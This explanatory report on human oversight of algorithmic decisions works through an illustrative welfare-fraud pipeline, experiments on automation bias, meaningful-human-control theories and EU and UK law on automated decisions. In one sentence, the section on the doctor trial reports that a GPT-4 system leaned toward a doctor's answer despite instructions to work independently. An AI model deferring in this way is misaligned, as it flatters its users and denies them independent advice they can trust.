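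About a third of the professionals decided alone. Another third saw grades from a "generic" system that used gender and nationality and favoured men and Germans. The rest saw grades from a "fair" system that ignored both. The researchers told participants which system they had, and warned users of the generic system that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals followed both systems equally often. Those who decided alone favoured women. With the fair system this preference disappeared, and with the generic system it became a preference for men. The generic system also led participants to discriminate against Italians. People's own preferences still influenced their choices whichever system they used, so a fair system did not guarantee fair choices.

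Participants often ignored the system's grades, which Gaudeul and colleagues describe as algorithm aversion, meaning reluctance to use a system's advice. Even when one applicant's grade was well above the other's, participants chose the higher-graded applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by always following the advice. Yet the system's bias still changed whom they chose.

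This counts against using override rates to measure good oversight. People can disagree with a system often and still absorb its prejudice or add their own, though some of the guidance in Green's survey treats frequent agreement as a sign that nobody is really reviewing the system. In follow-up interviews, participants asked for clearer guidance on when to override, and said they put their company's interests above their own view of fairness. A welfare investigator whose manager wants more recoveries might do the same.

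Participants in a University of Washington experiment followed biased advice more closely. They picked three of five job candidates to interview, and their choices mirrored the racial bias in simulated AI recommendations, according to HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*. Both experiments used short, artificial tasks. According to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), most work on oversight either uses such controlled tasks or is purely conceptual, so little is known about how reviewers behave in their actual jobs.

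### Whether a person improves on the system

A reviewer who misses many errors may still be worth having if the reviewer and the system together do better than the system alone. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. They measured differences with Hedges' *g*, the gap between two average performances in standard deviations. Combinations did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than the better of the person or the AI alone (*g* = −0.23). The loss was concentrated in tasks where people chose between fixed options, as reviewers of flags do.

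The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. The combination beat both when people outperformed the AI (*g* = 0.46), but it did worse than the AI alone when the AI outperformed people (*g* = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with one experimental design that other researchers had applied to different tasks.

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI |
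|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Their explanation is that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when the AI is wrong. If this is right, human review works best where an agency has least reason to automate. A better system may also make the same reviewer less useful, unless the reviewer has information the system lacks.

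Most of the AI in those experiments was of older kinds. In October 2026, the same researchers published a follow-up on generative AI, which produces text or other content (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026, in *AutoAnalysis*). They pooled 1,955 results from 420 papers. People working with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (*g* = −0.35), although only 171 results allowed the second comparison. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so some of the data may be wrong. The match with the 2024 review is still reassuring, because people compiled that review from almost entirely different studies.

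A welfare agency cannot decide what to do from these averages alone. Measures of overall performance usually count a wrong accusation and a missed overpayment equally, but an agency might consider one worse than the other. Also, in most experiments in the 2024 review, the person and the system each made the whole decision. The 2026 analysis found better results where they divided the work, though it could not show that the division was the cause. In the pipeline, software could compare a million records while an investigator telephoned the employer to get information that is not in any score.

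### Reviewing 57,500 flags

Suppose the agency has an investigator spend ten minutes on every flag before a letter goes out. That takes about 9,600 hours, or nearly a year's work for six full-time staff. Suppose investigators who form their own view of a claim cancel 60% of the wrong flags, and that seeing the score first reduces this to 25%. The table assumes, generously, that they never cancel a correct flag. All the figures are illustrative.

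| | No review | Reviewers cancel 60% | Reviewers cancel 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong flags cancelled | 0 | 29,700 | 12,375 |
| Wrong flags remaining | 49,500 | 19,800 | 37,125 |
| Share of remaining flags that are wrong | 86% | 71% | 82% |
| Staff time per wrong flag cancelled | none | 19 minutes | 46 minutes |

The better reviewers spare 29,700 people a letter, a large benefit for six salaries. But most of the letters that still go out are wrong. Reviewers would have to cancel about 84% of the wrong flags for half of the remaining flags to be right. The other group of reviewers leaves 17,325 more people wrongly accused than the better group does. A staffing report would not show this difference, because both groups read every file and take the same time.

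The agency could reach the same 19,800 wrong flags without any reviewers by cutting the formula's wrong-flag rate from 5% to 2%. This supports Green's view that agencies should fix a bad algorithm before asking people to compensate for it. If the agency improved the formula and kept the reviewers, and they still cancelled 60% of the wrong flags, only 7,920 would remain. But they might cancel a smaller share, because the wrong flags that a better formula still produces are likely to be the more convincing ones.

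An average catch rate also doesn't show which errors reviewers catch. They may easily spot an extra zero the system has added to a claimant's income. But the cleaner's file shows two employers and two sets of earnings, as the script recorded them, so a reviewer who reads it carefully for ten minutes might only confirm the mistake.

### Designs that improve review

The simplest improvement is to have reviewers record a judgement before they see the system's. Green, though sceptical, cites experiments in which this helped. It is hard to arrange in the pipeline because investigators know that every claim in the queue has been flagged. The agency could mix in an equal number of unflagged claims without identifying them. That would double the work to about 19,200 hours, but it would also find some of the overpayments the system missed.

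Judging first does not always produce better decisions. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which 70 doctors diagnosed difficult cases with a version of GPT-4. Doctors who judged first scored 75% on their own and 82% after seeing the AI's analysis. Doctors who had the analysis from the start scored 85%, which was not significantly higher overall, but they did significantly better on the final diagnosis and next steps. The AI alone had the highest average. The trial therefore shows how well doctors use advice that is usually good, but gives little evidence of whether they would catch bad advice. When the AI received a doctor's answer along with the case, its own analysis also appeared to lean towards that answer, despite instructions to work independently.

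Warnings about particular outputs are another promising design. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 doctors with AI training assessed six cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations, three of which contained deliberate errors. One group also saw the model's general accuracy and a traffic light for each case, based on accuracy ratings by three other language models. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher, with a margin of error from 1.4 to 13.9. The method depends on the other models detecting the first model's errors. If all three read the cleaner's file after the name-matching step, they would probably give her flag a green light.

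An agency can also withhold the system's advice when the system is uncertain. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) found that this limited the damage from giving clinicians wrong advice, but increased the number of conditions they missed. Some people take the absence of advice to mean that nothing is wrong.

An agency can counter the prevalence effect by adding cases to the queue whose answers it already knows. Epping and colleagues tried this on a platform where people label medical images for prizes. Of the images that needed labels, 20% showed cancerous cells. The researchers mixed in images with known answers and gave people feedback on those. When half of the known images showed cancerous cells, instead of 20%, people missed fewer cancerous cells in the unlabelled images. The trade-off is that people who expect more positives also raise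 more false alarms.

Seeding would also let the welfare agency measure its reviewers' catch rate instead of assuming one. The agency could slip 200 flags that it had already investigated and found to be wrong into the queue, then count how many the reviewers cancelled. If they cancelled 50, their catch rate would be about 25%, give or take six points, and a manager could no longer describe the review as a reliable safeguard. The test covers only the kinds of error that the agency already knows about. If nobody there has noticed that the script splits some employers in two, none of the 200 flags will contain that fault.

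## What would make human oversight real

A manager would learn from the seeded flags how many known errors the reviewers catch, but not what the reviewers would need to catch the others. Philosophers, psychologists and lawyers have proposed several standards for genuine oversight, which are easier to compare when applied to one caseworker. He reviews flagged claims in the example pipeline before any letter goes out. He has ten minutes for each, and his screen shows the score and the records the software has joined. He can cancel a flag if he writes a reason, and his manager sets him a monthly target for money recovered. His next file is the cleaner's, in which the name-matching script has counted one job as two.

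### Tracking and tracing

"Meaningful human control" comes from the debate over autonomous weapons. Many governments and campaigners agreed that people should keep such control over the use of force, but nobody had a detailed theory of what it meant. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) built one from the view of the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza that people control an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. An agoraphobic who sees someone in trouble in the street but cannot bring himself to go out lacks this control because his fear blocks a reason he accepts. A victim of brainwashing lacks it because the process behind the action belongs to someone else.

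Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat a machine as part of the process through which people act. For them, a decision-making system is under meaningful human control only if it meets two conditions:

- **Tracking:** the system responds, demonstrably and verifiably, to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances.
- **Tracing:** at least one person who designs or uses the system is able to understand what it can do and what effects it may have, and also that others may legitimately hold that person responsible for those effects.

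Tracking depends on what the system would do if the facts were different. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe software that learned to tell photographs of wolves from those of huskies. It succeeded only because most of the wolves stood in snow, and it would have called a husky in snow a wolf. The pipeline makes the same kind of mistake with the cleaner, because it responds to the number of spellings, not the number of jobs. It flags her although she has not hidden a second job, just as it would if she had.

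The caseworker can fix this because the "system" includes the people who work in it. If he rings the employer and cancels the flag, instead of only reading his screen, the agency's decision depends on how many jobs the cleaner had. The agency could also change the system's surroundings. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest separate lanes for self-driving cars that cannot deal safely with cyclists. Similarly, the agency could have employers report wages under a registration number, so that no script has to match names.

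Tracing often fails because one person understands the system and another feels responsible for it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine programmers who know a weapon's limits but think commanders are responsible for its use, and commanders who accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon. In the pipeline, the engineer knows the script sometimes treats one employer as two but assumes caseworkers will notice, while the caseworker, who knows he must answer for the letter, assumes the records are right.

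He is in much the same position as Herbert, a fictional manager in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* (Kozlovski, 2025), which takes the example from earlier work. Herbert rejects a job applicant on the advice of accredited software, not knowing that it is biased against Black women. He is not to blame, because he had good reason to trust the software. But he cannot explain the rejection, except by saying what the software recommended.

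A system can meet either condition without the other. Suppose a contractor builds a pipeline that judges every claim correctly, but its engineers consider the results the agency's concern and nobody at the agency learns how the pipeline works. The decisions track the right reasons, but they do not trace back to anyone. Now suppose a manager wants to flag only people who were overpaid. Before the launch, she learns that the script splits employers and knows that claimants will rightly blame her, but she launches it anyway to meet a deadline. The wrong flags trace back to her, but they do not track her reason for flagging people.

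Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss a commander who gains an advantage by knowingly using a weapon that cannot obey the laws of war. They hold that this case meets both of their conditions for meaningful human control, because the weapon responds to the commander's reasons, however bad. They accept that a system under such control can still serve bad goals. Robodebt might therefore also meet the conditions, if the relevant reason was to save money. The standard protects claimants only after somebody has settled whose reasons count.

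Another problem, Kozlovski argues, is that reasons often fail to favour one option. The philosopher Joseph Raz gave the example of someone choosing between a career in law and a career as a clarinettist. Neither may be better, yet it would be odd to call them exactly equal. The agency may face a similar choice between collecting and waiving the debt of the man who reported his income late because his mother was dying. Even if software took account of every relevant reason, there might be no right answer for it to find. Kozlovski examines three proposals for how a system should select and rank reasons and finds that none solves this problem. He discusses Ruth Chang's view that people settle such choices by committing themselves to an option, which gives them a new reason to prefer it. If Chang is right, the agency has grounds to leave the decision to an official who will stand by it.

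### What a reviewer needs

Tracking and tracing apply to a whole system and give little guidance on what to give the caseworker. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) start from the individual overseer in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*. They see reducing risk as the main purpose of oversight, and argue that an overseer is effective if and only if four conditions hold.

| Condition | Definition | The caseworker with the cleaner's file |
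|---|---|---|
| Causal power | Can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects | Met, if the letter waits for him and a cancelled flag stays cancelled |
| Epistemic access | Knows enough about the situation, including the risk and how to reduce it | Not met, because the screen shows two employers and gives no hint that they are one |
| Self-control | Can decide on any available course of action and carry it out | Doubtful by the fortieth file of the day |
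| Fitting intentions | Wants to reduce risks, with due regard for other people's interests | Doubtful, because his target rewards him for confirming flags |

An overseer may only appear to have causal power. Sterz and colleagues use the term "pseudo-option" for an option that makes no real difference, such as a stop button that does not work. The caseworker's option to cancel the cleaner's flag would be a pseudo-option if the pipeline processed the same two records overnight and flagged her again. She would still get the letter, even though the agency's log would show a human override.

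The caseworker's recovery target creates what Sterz and colleagues call a role conflict. They describe a personnel manager who must invite the best candidates and also guard against unfair rankings by the software. If the only way to correct an unfair ranking is to invite people who look weaker on paper, the manager has a reason not to correct it. An agency could avoid this conflict by giving the target to one employee and the review to another.

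On this account, causal power, epistemic access and self-control together make someone morally responsible, so an effective overseer is a morally responsible person with the right intentions. Therefore, if the agency gave the caseworker no way to discover that the two employers were one, he was not responsible for missing it, and the agency cannot fairly use him as a moral crumple zone. The account's weakness is that it does not settle how much knowledge is "sufficient". Sterz and colleagues leave this vague on purpose, because overseeing a factory robot and overseeing university admissions require different things. But a manager could use the vagueness to declare that ten minutes and one screen are enough.

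Overseers seem to notice when they have no real choice. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants oversaw a drone that crashed. Those without a meaningful choice felt they had known less, and saw a weaker link between their actions and the crash, than those who had one. Feeling responsible is different from being responsible, but a caseworker who believes his decision changes nothing has little reason to look into a case.

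The design of the job also affects whether people keep trying. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, gave psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check 82 test answers graded by an AI, or about 15 seconds per answer. Participants often tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about looking for the AI's typical weaknesses or concentrating on borderline grades. They also wanted a clear role and contact with other overseers. These were small design workshops, so they are better evidence of how the work feels than of how many errors people catch.

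### Judging oversight by the harm it prevents

A caseworker could satisfy all four conditions and prevent very little, for example if the agency sent him only claims that were easy to get right. Gaube and colleagues therefore judge oversight by its results. In their framework it is effective to the extent that it makes harm from the system less likely or less severe. They list three ways to achieve this, each more demanding than the last:

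- **Handover:** a person takes over when the system fails or reaches the limits of its competence. The caseworker might handle every claim with a missing tax record.
- **Error detection:** a person recognises a bad output and decides whether to override it, as the caseworker should do with the cleaner's flag.
- **Synergy:** a person overrides bad outputs and accepts good ones, ideally until the two together do better than either alone.

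Synergy is the safer of these goals because it also counts the mistakes that overseers introduce. Suppose the caseworkers stopped reading and cancelled every second flag. Of the 57,500 flags, 49,500 are wrong, so they would spare about 24,750 honest claimants a letter. A report on harm prevented would look excellent, even though they would also have let 4,000 real overpayments through. An agency that wants to know whether its reviewers add anything should compare their cancellations with the same number made at random.

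Gaube and colleagues also divide oversight into layers. The caseworker belongs to the real-time layer, where people correct single outputs before they do harm. People in the systemic layer look at many outputs together and redesign or retrain the system, and people in the compliance layer enforce laws and contracts. The cleaner's problem, which is very hard to see in one file, is much easier to see across a thousand. An analyst who sorted cancelled flags by cause would find the same employers listed under two spellings, if caseworkers had recorded why they cancelled each flag and somebody had the job of reading their reasons. When Gaube and colleagues tried the framework on a hiring system, they found a risk that two official overseers would each leave a problem to the other.

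A standard based on results is harder to meet without real oversight than one based on job descriptions. It is also expensive to apply, because the agency has to investigate a random sample far more thoroughly than the caseworkers do in order to find out which flags were wrong.

### Nine jobs for a human in the loop

Reducing harm is only one reason to involve a person. In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) complain that lawmakers who require a human rarely say what the human is for. They identify nine roles but do not claim the list is complete.

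| Role | Purpose | Example in the pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Improve the system's decisions | A caseworker cancels the cleaner's flag |
| Resilience | Act as a backstop, or stop the system in an emergency | A technician halts the mailing after a faulty update |
| Justificatory | Give reasons that make a decision more legitimate | An official explains to a claimant why the agency wants proof |
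| Dignitary | Protect the dignity of the people affected | An official listens to the man whose mother was dying |
| Accountability | Bear liability or censure | The manager who set the threshold answers for it |
| Stand-in | Serve as proof that something has been done, or represent human values | The agency announces that a person sees every flag |
| Friction | Slow the process down | No batch of letters leaves until someone releases it |
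| Warm body | Preserve a human job | A caseworker keeps his post after software takes over his work |
| Interface | Connect the system to its users | A clerk helps a claimant who cannot use the online form |

One person may hold several of these roles, but someone who is good at one may not be good at another. The manager should answer for the threshold because she chose it and can change it, but she doesn't read the files and wouldn't correct any mistakes. A patient official who lets claimants tell their story may be poor at spotting duplicated entries. Someone whose job is to slow the letters down will look inefficient to a supervisor who thinks the job is to clear a backlog.

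Correction covers three tasks: fixing factual errors, adapting decisions to unusual circumstances, and countering bias. These tasks can conflict. A caseworker who makes exceptions for claimants with a good explanation adapts decisions sensibly, but he may end up favouring people who write well.

Michigan's unemployment agency shows why the purpose of human oversight should be decided first. Its fraud system, MIDAS, sent questionnaires to online mailboxes that people often did not check. If nobody replied, it began to take money from their wages and tax refunds. Crootof and colleagues report that an audit found 93% of its fraud findings to be wrong, compared with 44% where a person had also reviewed the case. After a class action, the state promised to involve a person in every finding of fraud. The reviewed cases may have differed from the others, so the figures do not prove that reviewers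 halved the error rate. Even if they did, they still left 44% of findings wrong, which is a failure if their purpose was to correct errors but adequate if they were only meant to be stand-ins.

### From the reviewer to the institution

Giving people more control can make a system more dangerous. In 2017 the captain of the American destroyer USS John McCain switched its new navigation system to manual because it was prone to errors. He didn't know that this turned off several safeguards and let sailors transfer the steering between stations by accident. The notice showing which station was steering was so small that two helmsmen missed it. The ship hit another vessel and ten sailors died. The Navy charged the captain with homicide, then committed nearly half a billion dollars to installing a modified version of the same system on its destroyers. Crootof and colleagues use this case to support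 their main recommendation, that lawmakers should regulate the whole human-in-the-loop system instead of just inserting a person.

Green's proposal for government algorithms would do this in two stages. An agency would first have to justify in writing why an algorithm suits the decision, and show by experiment that the planned form of oversight works. The public or its representatives would then review that justification, and the agency could not use the system without their approval. An agency whose caseworkers had cancelled only a quarter of the wrong flags deliberately planted among their cases would struggle to pass the first stage. The second stage would have changed events in Amsterdam, where elected council members heard about the Smart Check pilot only in the month it was due to begin.

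This takes time, which delays useful systems as well as harmful ones. Accidents are also easier to study by experiment than rights are, because people disagree about what a fair result would be. And public approval cannot replace legal protection, because a majority may approve a system that treats an unpopular minority badly.

Johann Laux, a contributor to *Keeping an Eye on AI*, has proposed designing oversight around "institutionalised distrust", an idea from the sociologist Piotr Sztompka. Sztompka argued that people can trust democracies precisely because they have precautions, such as elections, courts and separate powers, in case officials fail or cheat. Laux applies six such precautions to the people who oversee AI: they must justify their role, hold it for limited periods, take some decisions collectively, have limited powers, face complaints and legal challenges, and work transparently.

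In the welfare agency, this could mean that an outside auditor, whom the agency does not choose and cannot reappoint, inspects the name-matching script instead of relying on the engineer's word. This kind of distrust was missing in Robodebt, where the Ombudsman gave weight to a signed assurance that the scheme was lawful. The precautions also have drawbacks. An auditor who leaves after three years takes their knowledge of the pipeline with them. Having several people decide can cancel out individual mistakes, but groups can also amplify them, and two reviewers who disagree cannot settle a decision by majority.

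Banks (2026) argues in *Humans-around-the-loop* that people produce expertise by working with others, rather than each professional holding it ready to apply to any machine. Good oversight therefore depends on relations among the professionals who use a system, and on their relations with its developers and the people it affects. A precise-looking score may discourage a caseworker from asking a colleague for a second opinion, and over time he may become less willing to hear criticism.

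Banks does not test the theory, but it fits the cleaner's case well. One caseworker who sees two similar employer names will probably think nothing of it. If three caseworkers mention it over lunch, they may suspect a fault, and if they know the engineer, they can ask. The cleaner knew from the start that she had only one job, so an agency that leaves its telephone number off the letter cuts itself off from the person with the best information.

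Distrust and cooperation can interfere with each other. Caseworkers who expect an auditor to punish mistakes may stop discussing them informally with colleagues. The agency could reduce this risk by letting staff report faults without penalty and having the auditor focus on how managers respond.

### Whether the standards are attainable at high volume

Illustrative figures suggest that a large agency could afford to review every flag thoroughly before it accuses anyone. Suppose that, to have real epistemic access, a caseworker must call the employer and check the payslips, which takes 45 minutes instead of ten. Reviewing 57,500 flags would then take about 43,000 hours, or some 26 full-time staff instead of six. If a better formula cut the flags to 16,000, half of them right, seven people could do the work. Where software must act within moments, as with card payments, nobody can review each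 decision first, so oversight has to come from the systemic and compliance layers.

Software can also select the cases that people see. Sterz and colleagues describe a method called conformal prediction, in which the software gives a set of possible answers that contains the right one with a probability fixed in advance. The software decides if the set has one answer, and a person chooses if it has several. For some tasks, this has made the joint decisions more accurate. The method suits the pipeline less well. With a 95% guarantee, the set could miss the right answer in up to 50,000 of a million claims. Since a claim is either in order or not, those sets could contain only the wrong answer, so none of those claims would reach a person.

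Himmelreich (2026), in *Humans Out of the Loop*, raises a more radical objection to human oversight as a near-universal prescription, arguing that people should often not intervene. He argues that people who receive advice from AI mistake hard cases for easy ones, so they ignore the advice when it would help them most. He recommends that decision-makers who recognise this weakness commit in advance to following the AI.

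This is good advice when the system is more accurate than the reviewer and the reviewer has no extra information. It would have helped most of the bail judges who overrode an algorithm and did worse than it did. It would be bad advice in the example pipeline, where 86% of the flags are wrong and one telephone call can reveal what the software missed. An agency would need to know which situation it was in before it stopped reviewers from overriding the system, and it can find out only by having people check a sample of the results.

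An agency that cannot meet these standards at its current volume can flag fewer claims, or keep the flags and make them less harmful. If it wrote to ask the cleaner whether her two employers are the same company, and gave her a number to ring, she could answer in five minutes.

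## What the law counts as a human decision

EU and UK data protection laws set special conditions for automated decisions, but only for serious ones in which no person played a real part. A letter asking the cleaner whether her two employers are the same company does her little harm, and the law may not treat it as a decision about her. An agency can avoid these conditions by adding a caseworker, so courts and regulators have had to work out how much the caseworker must do for the decision to count as human.

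### Article 22 of the GDPR

The EU's main rule is Article 22 of the GDPR, which gives people a right not to be subject to certain automated decisions. According to Rijo (2026), in *Explaining automated decision-making*, it applies only if three conditions hold:

1. There is a decision about a person.
2. The decision rests solely on automated processing.
3. The decision has a legal effect on the person, or a similarly significant one.

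Refusing a social benefit has a legal effect. The GDPR's examples of similarly significant effects are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without any human intervention.

An organisation may still automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. If it relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. A welfare agency would normally need an authorising law, because a benefit is not a contract and someone who needs the money is hardly free to refuse consent. That law must contain suitable safeguards, but Article 22 does not specify them. The cleaner's right to speak to a person therefore depends partly on what the legislature wrote.

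In 2017 guidelines, the EU's data protection authorities wrote that human involvement must be meaningful and "not a token review", so an agency cannot avoid Article 22 by adding someone who approves everything. They also read Article 22 as a prohibition, so an organisation must comply even if nobody objects.

### When a score is the decision

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, scores people on how likely they are to repay their debts. After a lender refused someone a loan, the applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated their score. SCHUFA gave only general information and argued that the lender had made the decision. In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that a score can itself be an automated decision if the organisation that receives the score "draws strongly" on it.

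The court wanted to close a gap in protection. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, the applicant would have had to ask the lender about a calculation it had not made and probably could not explain. SCHUFA could have explained it but would have had no duty to do so.

It is hard to say how much reliance is too much. How often staff agree with the score means little without knowing how often the score is right. In the example pipeline, only 8,000 of the 57,500 flags are correct, so caseworkers who never made a mistake would confirm about 14% of them. If they confirm 95%, they are plainly relying on the system. But if 95% of the flags were correct, careful caseworkers would also confirm about 95%. A court would need to know what the caseworkers looked at and what happened when the evidence contradicted the score.

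The SCHUFA ruling also concerned two separate organisations. If a contractor scores the claims and the welfare agency nearly always follows them, the contractor may be making automated decisions under Article 22. If the agency does its own scoring, the cleaner already knows whom to ask, and the main question is whether its caseworker's review is real.

### Uber, Ola and symbolic review

Courts in Amsterdam considered that question in cases about drivers for the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. In 2021 the district court found that Uber's closure of drivers' accounts over alleged fraud was not solely automated, because it accepted Uber's explanation that a team of employees had investigated the drivers. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled in favour of some of the drivers because Uber had not shown that its employees' part was more than symbolic. An organisation that relies on human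 review must therefore be ready to prove what its reviewers did.

In the Ola case, the district court found that the company made an automated decision when its system deducted money from drivers for rides classified as invalid. No employee was involved before the deduction, so the court did not have to judge the quality of any human review.

The district court also held that Uber's automatic block on one driver's account was not significant enough for Article 22 because it was temporary. The Dutch data protection authority has since been stricter, fining Uber about 825 million euros for conduct that included temporary deactivations, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. Between 2018 and 2022, Uber's system suspended drivers for suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and it permanently deactivated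 some whose ratings stayed low. Drivers lost their income from Uber while suspended.

The investigation began with complaints from 171 French drivers. Monique Verdier, the authority's deputy chair, said a human should have reviewed the decisions first, according to Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026). Uber has stopped the practices but appealed the fine, and no court has given a final ruling.

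The disagreement over temporary blocks would matter to the cleaner if the pipeline suspended her benefit until she sent in her payslips. If she couldn't pay her rent in the meantime, the effect would be serious, even if the agency called the suspension a short administrative pause and later repaid her in full. The authority's approach therefore suits her case better.

### What an agency has to explain

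The GDPR also entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. The Court of Justice clarified this phrase in February 2025 in a case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone company had refused someone a contract costing about ten euros a month because an automated check suggested they could not afford it.

The court held that an organisation must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. A complicated formula is not enough. One suitable method is to say how much different data would have changed the result. An organisation that wants to protect a trade secret must show the information to the authority or court, which decides how much the person may see. Rijo reports that an Austrian court applied the ruling in May 2025 and gave a credit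 agency four weeks to supply the information.

Such an explanation could solve the cleaner's problem. Suppose the agency flags scores above 70, and tells her that she scored 80 because its records show two employers, but would have scored 35 with one. She would immediately see what had gone wrong.

But this duty is clearest for decisions that fall under Article 22. If a caseworker has genuinely reviewed the flag, the agency can argue that a human made the decision and that it owes her less information about the score than if the software had decided alone. The EU's AI Act reduces this problem through a separate right to an explanation, which can cover decisions people make with the help of high-risk systems.

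### The proposal to rewrite Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR in its Digital Omnibus package. Article 22 would state when organisations may make automated decisions, instead of giving people a right not to be subject to them. The proposal would also change the exception for automated decisions that are "necessary" for a contract. On a strict reading of the present law, a bank cannot rely on this exception to automate loan decisions that its staff could make. Under the proposal, automation could be "necessary" even if a person could have made the same decision.

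The data protection authorities objected less strongly to the change to Article 22 than to other parts of the package. In *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a summary of their joint opinion, the EDPB and EDPS urge lawmakers to reject a narrower definition of personal data, but list the Article 22 change among those that need "fine-tuning" and ask for clarification to make it meaningful and legally sound. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, went further, warning that automated decisions could become the default in employment, credit and access to services, and that human intervention could become a formality.

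The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, seems to have moved partway back. In March 2026, EDRi welcomed a compromise text that appeared to leave Article 22's structure alone, in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The explanatory text of a later draft, the Council's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), dated 22 June, again describes a right not to be subject to automated decisions, but keeps the Commission's point about contracts. It adds that an organisation with several equally effective automated methods should choose the least intrusive. This protects people's privacy but doesn't give them a human decision, because all the methods the organisation is choosing from are automated.

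The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, and its wording on automated decisions may differ from the June draft. The European Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027, according to Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026). Any line can still change before the institutions reach a deal, according to KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026). Until then, the existing Article 22 applies.

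The change to the contract exception would help banks, employers and companies such as Uber more than welfare agencies. An agency that pays benefits under a statute would still need a law authorising automated decisions.

### The UK's move to permission with safeguards

The UK kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU, and has now changed it more than the EU has changed the original. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D from 5 February 2026. The new rules do not apply to decisions made before then. Erskine-Fox describes the change in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards".

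An organisation no longer needs a contract, explicit consent or a special law for most significant automated decisions. It still needs one of the usual legal grounds for using personal data, and stricter limits apply if the decision relies on sensitive information such as health or ethnicity. Whether it is a company or a public agency, it must also give people information about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

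Article 22A defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, explains the phrase in ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), where ADM stands for automated decision-making. Under this draft guidance, the person involved should:

- review the decision at a point where the review can affect the outcome
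- be able to influence the outcome
- have the discretion and authority to change the decision
- have the training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks
- take into account the relevant data and factors behind the decision.

The person should meet these criteria in every case, before the decision takes effect. Spot checks are not enough, because nobody looks at the cases outside the sample. Designing the system or typing in the data doesn't count as meaningful involvement either. In the ICO's example, an employer's clocking-in system flags an employee for lateness. There is meaningful human involvement if a manager reviews the data and then decides to issue a warning.

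Floridi and Taddeo left open whether people who move from judging cases to designing systems still take part in the decisions. Under the ICO's criteria they do not, because a designer makes no choice about a particular person.

The draft is less clear about what counts as a decision. Under it, a system that only applies a simple rule set by a human, such as which payment cards a shop accepts, makes no decision of its own. Robodebt's averaging is better seen as a decision, because it drew a conclusion about what each person had earned in each fortnight, which is an evaluation of personal information. An agency might still argue that the averaging was just a rule. The ICO also lists fines and tax liabilities among decisions with legal effects, even though computers often work these out from fixed rules. The final guidance would be more useful if it explained when applying a rule becomes a decision.

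The consultation on the March 2026 draft closed on 29 May, but the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), published on 13 November, still lists its guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming. The guidance will also inform a statutory code of practice, according to the ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026). A draft impact assessment by the ICO (2026) refers to evidence that organisations apply meaningful human involvement inconsistently. Ministers can make regulations about what does or does not count as meaningful involvement, so a future government could loosen or tighten the test without a new Act.

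### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The test in data protection law is whether a person took part in a decision. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers high-risk AI systems and is about whether people can oversee them. These systems include those that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits, or to reduce or reclaim those benefits.

The provider, usually the company that develops the system, must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The provider can build safeguards into the system or tell the organisation using it what to put in place. Overseers must be able to:

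- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
- interrupt the system safely.

Article 26 of the Act requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. If the welfare agency built the example pipeline itself, it would have both sets of duties.

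Article 14 does not generally require a person to approve each result. The main exception is for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, where two people must usually confirm a match before anyone acts on it. For other systems, oversight can vary with the risk, the system's autonomy and how people use it. A welfare system that decided claims alone could therefore comply with Article 14 but still violate Article 22 if no law authorised it to decide alone.

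Article 14 requires providers to make good oversight possible, but its weakness is that it sets no minimum for how many errors overseers should catch. The word "effectively" gives a regulator some room to demand better evidence, such as results from flags the agency has planted in the queue.

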